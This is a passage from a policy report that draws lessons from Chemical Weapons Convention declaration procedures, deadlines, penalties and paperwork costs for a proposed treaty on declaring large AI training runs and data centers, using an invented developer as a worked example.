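
| Mistake in a chemical declaration | What goes wrong | Likely counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that only mixes bought ingredients declares itself a producer | Inspectors make a wasted trip | A data center with no AI chips declares its ordinary servers |
| A firm counts polymers or inorganic chemicals | Its total is too high | A developer counts all the parameters of a model that uses only some for each token |
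| A state discovers an old site and files only the latest form | Earlier national totals stay wrong | An operator adds a forgotten cluster without correcting past inventories |
| A site gets a new code after a sale | One site looks like two | A data center changes operator and appears to be new |
| A plant starts extra work without five days' notice | Inspectors plan with old information | A developer starts a run that it has not declared |

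The last mistake is common. The OPCW often learns of additional activities only from the next annual declaration or during an inspection.

Omitting a site from a declaration has also caused problems. If a Schedule 2 or 3 site disappears from a state's declaration, the OPCW can't tell whether its output fell below the threshold or an official forgot the form. For unscheduled chemicals, it assumes that a missing form means nothing has changed. Some national authorities thought that leaving a closed plant out of an update would remove it from the list, so inspectors went to sites that had nothing left to inspect. In 2008, the OPCW recommended that states replace the whole list every year. They now do this for about 99 per cent of these plants, and wasted inspections have become less common.

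### What the OPCW can do about it

The OPCW's first response is a reminder, which it sends to every member in January. If a declaration has errors or gaps, the OPCW can ask the state for clarification. Under a 2004 Council decision, the state should reply within 90 days, but its reply can simply describe the steps it is taking to find an answer.

The procedure is slightly stricter if the problem prevents the OPCW from working out whether it may inspect a site. Suppose the organisation finds such a gap in a declaration and writes to the state on 30 April:

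1. On 29 June, after 60 days without an answer, it sends a reminder.
2. On 29 July, the 90 days run out.
3. It tells the Council about the request before the next regular session, which is usually in October.

By then, more than nine months have passed since the end of the year that the declaration covers.

The Council is unlikely to do much about routine lateness. At its March 2026 session, it "noted" the latest report on timeliness, and the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) covers the matter in one sentence.

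Members have faster procedures for suspected violations. Under Article IX, a state can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state, which then has ten days to answer. On 5 March 2026, five European countries used this procedure against Russia, under the agenda item on the use of chemical weapons. Russia replied on 13 March, but the procedure did not require the other governments to accept its answer, and the Council decided to keep the matter under review. France wrote to the Council again about the request in May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). A challenge inspection would go further, but no member requested one in 2024.

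The heaviest penalty within the organisation is suspension of a member's rights. Members suspended Syria's rights in 2021, after chemical attacks and years of false declarations. They restored them in 2026, although Syria had not fully met their original condition, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Members are unlikely to suspend a state over a late declaration, but a state that falls two years behind on its financial contributions normally loses its vote automatically.

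Governments can punish firms more easily than the OPCW can punish governments. Member states must have laws that make the Convention binding on companies and people, although the OPCW tracks those laws mainly through states' own replies to its questions (OPCW, 2025). The 1998 American law implementing the Convention set a civil penalty of up to $5,000, since raised for inflation, for each wilful failure to keep a required record or file a required report. Such a fine may encourage a chemical trader to file on time, but it has no effect on a government that then fails to pass the declaration on.

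### A three-month delay and a three-month run

Tarnfield's training run lasted from 1 March to 6 June 2027. Under the Convention's annual deadline, the report on it would be due at the end of March 2028. If Tarnfield's government were as late as Kuwait was, the report would arrive in March 2029, almost 22 months after the run ended. Over that time, at the recent rate of growth, the world's largest data center would become almost nine times as powerful.

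A late report still has some value, because inspectors could compare it with Aldermoor's records of chip-hours and find out that Tarnfield had broken a rule. But by then they could no longer visit during the training run or ask Tarnfield to stop it, and copies of the model's weights might be in several countries.

The clarification procedure, which allows 90 days for a reply, would also be too slow. Suppose Tarnfield had filed nothing, and on 10 March the international body noticed that an undeclared customer was using 96,000 of Aldermoor's chips. The government's answer would be due on 8 June, two days after the run ended. Article IX allows only ten days, which would make the answer due on 20 March. An AI treaty should apply the ten-day limit to any unexplained activity large enough to be a declarable run, and keep the 90 days for missing addresses and rounding errors.

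### Annual, quarterly or immediate

The table shows when the international body would first hear about Tarnfield's run under different systems, and what a three-month delay would do.

| System | First report | Three months late |
|---|---|---|
| Annual, due 90 days after the year ends | 30 March 2028, almost ten months after the run | End of June 2028 |
| Quarterly, due 30 days after the quarter ends | 30 April 2027, 37 days before the run ends | 30 July 2027, 54 days after it ends |
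| Notice five days before the run | 24 February 2027 | 24 May 2027, 13 days before it ends |
| Automatic report of a customer's chip-hours | 3 March 2027, the third day of the run | Unlikely, because the missing data would be obvious within a day |

Quarterly reports work here partly because of lucky timing. If Tarnfield had started a 90-day run on 1 April, the run would have finished on 29 June, a month before it first appeared in a report on 30 July. Quarterly reports suit chip inventories, which change more slowly, and the combined total for small experiments.

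Only a notice before the run reliably gives inspectors time to act. The Convention's experience suggests that this is also the filing people are most likely to forget, because it has no fixed date and depends on someone noticing that plans have changed. A treaty should therefore require both this notice and a quarterly report listing every large run that had started, continued or ended. A forgotten notice would then come to light within about four months instead of fifteen.

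The notice also has to pass through a national authority, where one official's week away could use up all five days. A shared electronic system could record the filing time and forward the notice within a day unless the authority objected. China and some other states might insist on approving each filing first, but the system could still show whether the firm or the government had caused the delay.

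### Making silence mean something

Compulsory nil declarations would be an improvement that takes little work. Each year, every member with no declarable data centers, training runs or models would have to say so. For the Convention, this would have meant about 90 more short forms for 2024. Under an AI treaty, every operator and developer above the declaration threshold could also be asked to confirm each quarter if it had no large runs to report. Under the American proposal of 2024, only companies that had already reported a run would have been asked for such confirmations.

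Requiring nil declarations makes a missing form an obvious breach, and means that a named official or executive has to sign a false statement to hide something. A nil declaration doesn't prove that there is nothing to find, but an honest official who has to sign one may check with a few companies first, which would help with the second of the five excuses for late filing.

Automatic reporting would prevent most cases in which someone forgets to declare. Tarnfield used about 2.3 million chip-hours a day, so it would have passed 6.9 million by the end of its third day, a tenth of what a run of 10^26 FLOP takes on H100s. Aldermoor's billing system could send an alert at that point without anyone filling in a form. The same software could reject a declaration with an empty field or a total that differed sharply from the previous one, which would catch some of the kinds of errors that chemical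 inspectors now find on site.

Software can also repeat the same mistake every day, and an operator that wants to cheat controls its own billing system. A live feed would tell anyone who broke into it how busy each large customer was. The feed should therefore cover only customers above the threshold and go to the national authority, which would pass on only an alert with a coded identity, and only when there was no matching declaration. Automatic reports could then be used to check the developer's own notice but not to replace it, because Aldermoor doesn't know what Tarnfield is training.

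### Penalties that matter to an AI company

A $5,000 fine would not deter Tarnfield, whose run cost about $450 million at $2 per chip-hour. A daily fine set as a percentage of the cost of the undeclared computing would work better. At 0.1 per cent a day, Tarnfield would owe $450,000 for each day of delay, or about $40 million after three months.

The penalties should allow for honest mistakes, because more than half of the chemical inspections in 2024 found something to add to a declaration. A firm that corrects its own error before anyone asks could pay nothing, and one that files late could pay the daily fine. Deliberately false declarations should carry much larger fines, with criminal charges for the executives who signed them. If every error led to a large fine, firms that discovered an old one would have a good reason not to report it.

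A ban on renting large amounts of computing to tenants who have not shown proof of a declaration might work better than fines, because Tarnfield would have to file before the run instead of paying afterwards. It would be less effective for companies that own their data centers, since the people checking for a declaration would work for the same firm as the people who want to start the run.

None of this helps if the government itself is late or wants to leave a national laboratory out of its declaration. A treaty could automatically suspend the vote of a state that missed two declarations in a row, as the Convention does over unpaid contributions. It could also require members to withhold AI chips from a state with overdue declarations, much as the Convention already restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it. The threat would be serious because most countries import all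 of their advanced chips.

It would have less influence on the United States, which designs most of those chips, or on China, which is building its own supply. Both countries filed their chemical declarations on time for 2024 and 2025. Under an AI treaty, the strongest reason for either to file on time would probably be that the other might stop filing if it didn't.

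## What declarations cost firms

The Commerce Department estimates that American chemical companies together spend about 3,700 hours a year on the Convention's paperwork, roughly the working time of two people. Declarations for AI would probably take many times as long, mainly because firms would file every quarter and the forms would be longer. The cost would still be small compared with the price of the computing.

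### Forms, records and hours

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) has a separate set of forms for each schedule. A site that makes a Schedule 2 chemical files a certification form and one form each for the site, the plant and the chemical. It files more forms if it sold the chemical within the United States, traded it abroad or plans to handle it next year. A Schedule 3 site needs four forms, and a maker of unscheduled organic chemicals needs three. The owner, the operator or a senior manager must certify that the information is true.

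Firms must also keep their supporting records for five years. Even the largest companies file fewer than 75 pages a year, according to the Commerce Department's *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms* (2025), which breaks down the hours like this:

| Filing | Hours each | Number | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 10.6 | 2 | 21 |
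| Schedule 2 | 11.9 | 64 | 762 |
| Schedule 3 | 2.5 | 86 | 215 |
| Unscheduled chemicals, full form | 5.3 | 363 | 1,924 |
| Unscheduled chemicals, "No Changes" form | 5.1 | 129 | 658 |
| Other notices, and replies to officials' questions | 0.2 to 5.1 | 60 | 118 |
| Total | | 704 | 3,698 |

At the department's assumed wage of $56.52 an hour, all this costs about $209,000 a year, and a full form for unscheduled chemicals costs about $300.

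The hour estimates rest on thin evidence. They come from a trial of the forms with nine companies before the American rules took effect, and only two tested the Schedule 3 forms. For Schedules 1 and 2, officials multiplied the average time per page for unscheduled chemicals by the number of pages. BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, gave the same hours per form in its *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999), when firms could file on floppy disks. The true total could easily be half or double the official one, but it would still be small.

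The number of firms is also uncertain. BIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) gives 725 "respondents", but that is the sum of 704 items in the table and 21 inspections, and one site may file several forms. BIS gave a similar figure, 779, in *Submission for OMB Review* (2019).

Hosting an inspection takes much longer than filing a form. The department allows 577 hours for each inspection, or 12,117 hours for 21, more than three times the total for declarations. The 577-hour figure comes from two mock inspections in the 1990s and is probably too high. Inspected firms report an average cost of $11,928, which would pay for only 211 hours at the department's wage. Even at 211 hours each, the inspections would take more staff time than all the year's declarations. The first seven American companies to host inspectors reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000, according to *Arms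 Control*, testimony given in 2000 by GAO, Congress's audit office.

### What firms feared before ratification

The cost to business was one of the main issues when the US Senate debated the Convention in 1997. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that April, the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. Joe Biden, its senior Democrat, put the number at about 2,000 and said 90 per cent of them would only have to complete one short form. The Chemical Manufacturers Association supported ratification, but Helms pointed out that it represented just 191 companies.

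Both senators' figures were too high. In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration still expected 2,201 respondents and 11,656 hours of paperwork a year, but a year later GAO described the Convention as affecting "over 300 companies". The largest error was in unscheduled chemicals, for which the bureau expected 1,911 declarations, almost four times as many as the department now receives. Officials made that forecast after years of surveying the industry, so any count of declarable data centers deserves at least as much caution.

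Opponents had a stronger case when they argued that the rules would be hardest on smaller firms. Helms quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had also run a drug company, as saying that big companies would cope "a whale of a lot better" than small and medium-sized ones. *Important Questions Remain* (1997), a paper by the Senate's Republican Policy Committee, added that many small firms probably did not know that the treaty could apply to them.

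### Small firms, traders and late discoveries

A small firm must read the same rules as a large one but spreads the cost over fewer sales. It may also lack the right staff. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999), the person preparing a declaration should be a trained chemist or chemical engineer. The bureau expected most sites to have one already, a reasonable assumption for a factory but less so for a trading company with five employees. The bureau did not know how many of the firms were small, but it estimated the average cost at about $1,000 per company, including inspections.

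Traders and other small users make up most of the firms that file in Britain. In 2024, 257 organisations reported amounts too small for a site declaration, while at most 80 filed declarations above the thresholds, according to the UK government. Including the small users makes Britain's national totals more complete, but it means many more firms have to file.

Some firms find out late that the Convention covers one of their chemicals. The schedules list whole families of chemicals, some with thousands of members, so nobody can publish a complete list for a purchasing clerk to search. A Schedule 2 site then has to check three years of records and may have to correct old declarations. When the American rules began, the government asked some firms for figures going back to 1994. After firms objected, it agreed not to treat a missing declaration as a violation if the necessary records no longer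 existed.

### What made the work lighter

Eighteen industry respondents sent the Bureau of Export Administration some 400 comments on its draft rules. The bureau dropped a demand for customs codes, allowed copies of most forms and moved the yearly deadline to 28 February. It also offered any firm a binding answer on whether a chemical was on the schedules.

The exemptions probably saved more work, because a firm outside the rules has no form to complete. The bureau exempted unscheduled chemicals in food and the products of oil refineries, and raised the concentration limit for most activities with Schedule 2 chemicals from 10 to 30 per cent. It also decided to count each plant separately, rejecting a reading of the Convention that adds together the plants on a site. A site whose three plants make 90, 30 and 10 kg of PFIB, a Schedule 2 chemical with a threshold of 100 kg, therefore does not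 have to make a declaration, although its total is 130 kg.

This kind of relief creates a problem for the OPCW, since differing national limits are one cause of mismatched trade figures. The parties to an AI treaty should therefore agree on its exemptions before the first declarations are due.

Shorter forms have saved little time. A maker of unscheduled chemicals whose activities have not changed can replace the full declaration with a single page. This saves only 0.2 of the 5.3 hours, because the firm still has to look up the year's production to confirm that nothing has changed.

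Electronic filing has helped the government as well as firms. In 1999, the Commerce Department expected to need nine full-time employees and ten contractors, some of them part-time, to handle declarations. It now counts three employees, though it also receives far fewer forms than it expected. In March 2025, the department asked for comments on the paperwork and received none. A serious burden would probably have drawn at least one complaint, though the lack of comments doesn't prove that firms are happy with the system.

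### An estimate for AI

Large computing firms have some advantages over chemical companies in preparing declarations. Five of them own most of the world's AI compute, and cloud providers already meter chip-hours to bill their customers. But their fleets and workloads can change every week, so a form compiled by hand may be out of date before it arrives. Most of the work would go into exceptions that software handles badly, such as chips under repair or a customer whose parent company is unclear.

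The estimate below uses four types of filing, each due every quarter:

| Filing | Hours each | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Short form for a site with 790 to 7,900 H100s | 6 | Slightly more than the form for unscheduled chemicals |
| Long form for a larger site | 40 | More than three times a Schedule 2 filing, because of serial numbers and network details |
| An operator's list of its large customers | 20 | A guess, with most of the time spent on ownership |
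| A developer's reports on its training runs and models | 250 | Three times the Commerce Department's 2024 estimate for a quarter |

The estimate is also based on one operator for every three sites, 50 developers with large training runs, and a cost of $200 for an hour of an engineer's or lawyer's time. For the number of sites, it uses the rough worldwide range at each threshold.

| Declaration threshold | Sites | Hours a year | Cost a year |
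|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW (36,000 H100s) | 100 to 300 | 69,000 to 106,000 | $14 million to $21 million |
| 11 MW (7,900 H100s) | 300 to 1,500 | 106,000 to 330,000 | $21 million to $66 million |
| 1.1 MW (790 H100s) | 1,000 to 5,000 | 141,000 to 507,000 | $28 million to $101 million |

For example, the low figure in the last row consists of 48,000 hours for 300 large sites, 17,000 for 700 smaller ones, 27,000 for customer lists and 50,000 for developers. The totals leave out inspections and the one-off work of writing the software and counting old chips.

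If American firms accounted for half of these hours, they would spend roughly 20 to 70 times as long on AI declarations at the lowest threshold as on chemical ones. But even the highest worldwide total, $101 million, is less than a quarter of what Tarnfield, the invented developer, spent on one training run.

Lowering the threshold from 7,900 chips to 790 adds many sites but raises the total hours by only a third to a half, because of the short form. A firm with a single site of 790 H100s would spend about $21,000 a year on its site form and customer list. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of those chips is worth almost $14 million, so the paperwork would cost about 0.15 per cent of that.

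The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit at 16 chips. A year's use of 16 H100s is worth about $280,000, and four short forms would cost $4,800, or 1.7 per cent of that. With tens of thousands of such clusters, officials would also need a great deal of time to read the forms.

### Checking it against the 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department estimated that its 2024 reporting rule for AI would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. In the Federal Register (2024), it estimated that zero to 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend an average of 333 hours a year, or 83 a quarter.

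Three business groups objected that this estimate was too low. CCIA's *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) says that it "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) gives the best reason, which is that a company would have to bring together the people who run its computers, build and test its models, forecast customers' demand and handle its legal affairs. SIIA's *Response to RIN 0694 AJ55 Establishing Reporting Requirements* (2024) makes a similar complaint and adds that start-ups could suffer most.

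None of the three gave its own figure. The Chamber also called 333 hours the department's maximum for each company, but it is the minimum. If only five companies shared the 5,000 hours, each would spend 1,000.

The groups were probably right that the estimate was low, at least for a company with many sites. On the assumptions above, a firm that trained large models and operated 20 data centers with more than 7,900 chips each would need 4,280 hours a year for its declarations, about 13 times the department's figure. The comparison is imperfect because the proposal covered only the very largest clusters but also asked about safety tests and security. The work would occupy two or three full-time employees and cost about $860,000 a year, while the firm's chips would provide computing worth at least $2.8 billion a year.

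#### How often to file

All three groups wanted fewer reports. The Chamber asked for one a year, and the other two asked for one or two. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the rule, suggested in its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) that the interval should depend on how long large training runs usually take, with extra reports for unexpected developments. For runs that last only a few months, this is better than a fixed schedule of one or two reports a year.

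CCIA proposed a more useful way to save time, by letting a company confirm that a cluster it had already reported was still running. The department promised something similar in its introduction to the rule, but the rule itself offered a short confirmation only to companies with no reportable activities. Chemical firms save little time with their "No Changes" form, but a data center operator could save much more if its inventory software checked for changes automatically.

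### Filing the same facts under several laws

A data center in Europe already reports its energy use, and its largest tenants may have to notify the European Commission of their models. A treaty would add another set of forms. For this reason, SIIA asked the Commerce Department to align its questions with those of other governments.

The chemical industry hoped to avoid the same problem, but its existing reports were unsuitable. American environmental rules did not cover all the chemicals on the schedules, applied only to manufacturers and had later deadlines. Existing reports on data centers have similar gaps, as they do not list the chips. A treaty could still reduce the extra work by using the same definitions as other laws. CCIA and SIIA recommended a common method of counting training compute, developed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the EU and a treaty accepted the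 same method, a developer could calculate the size of a run once and use the figure on both forms.

### Universities, open projects and small cloud firms

The 2024 proposal defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centers. The department expected only well-resourced technology companies to exceed its thresholds, but a treaty with lower thresholds could cover some academic clusters. Exempting universities altogether would be a mistake, because a developer could then train its models through a cooperating university laboratory. Britain's chemical rules also cover universities. A threshold of 790 H100s would exclude most universities, and the short form should be manageable for the rest.

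ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) warns that reporting could burden open-source projects disproportionately, since they often have no clear owner. But somebody has to rent or own the chips for a large training run, and a treaty could require that person or organisation to report. Volunteers who only contribute code would then not have to report anything.

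For small cloud firms, the hardest part of declaring would be tracing who owns their customers. Large providers have lawyers for this, but a firm with one data center may have to hire them. The national authority could do most of the tracing. It could also supply free filing software, as the Commerce Department does for chemical firms, and give new operators a few extra months for their first declaration.

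### When secrets cost more than staff time

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* lists American companies' main worries about the treaty, with the loss of trade secrets first and the cost of compliance last. AI companies may well have the same priorities. Suppose a leak of Tarnfield's training plan would cost it 1 per cent of the run's price, or $4.5 million, and preparing its own reports takes 1,000 hours a year, worth $200,000. If the annual chance of a leak were above about 4 per cent, the expected loss would exceed the cost of the paperwork.

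The Convention's early record is fairly reassuring, though the sample is small. GAO found that the first seven companies inspected could generally protect their proprietary information, and it found no case of an inspection bringing a company bad publicity.

The 2024 proposal had weak data security, since companies were to email their notifications. SIIA objected that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately would not help if an intruder could read the inbox. SIIA and CCIA both asked the department to collect less data and provide a safer way to submit it. A secure portal would cost the government money, but asking fewer questions would save firms time and reduce what a thief could learn.
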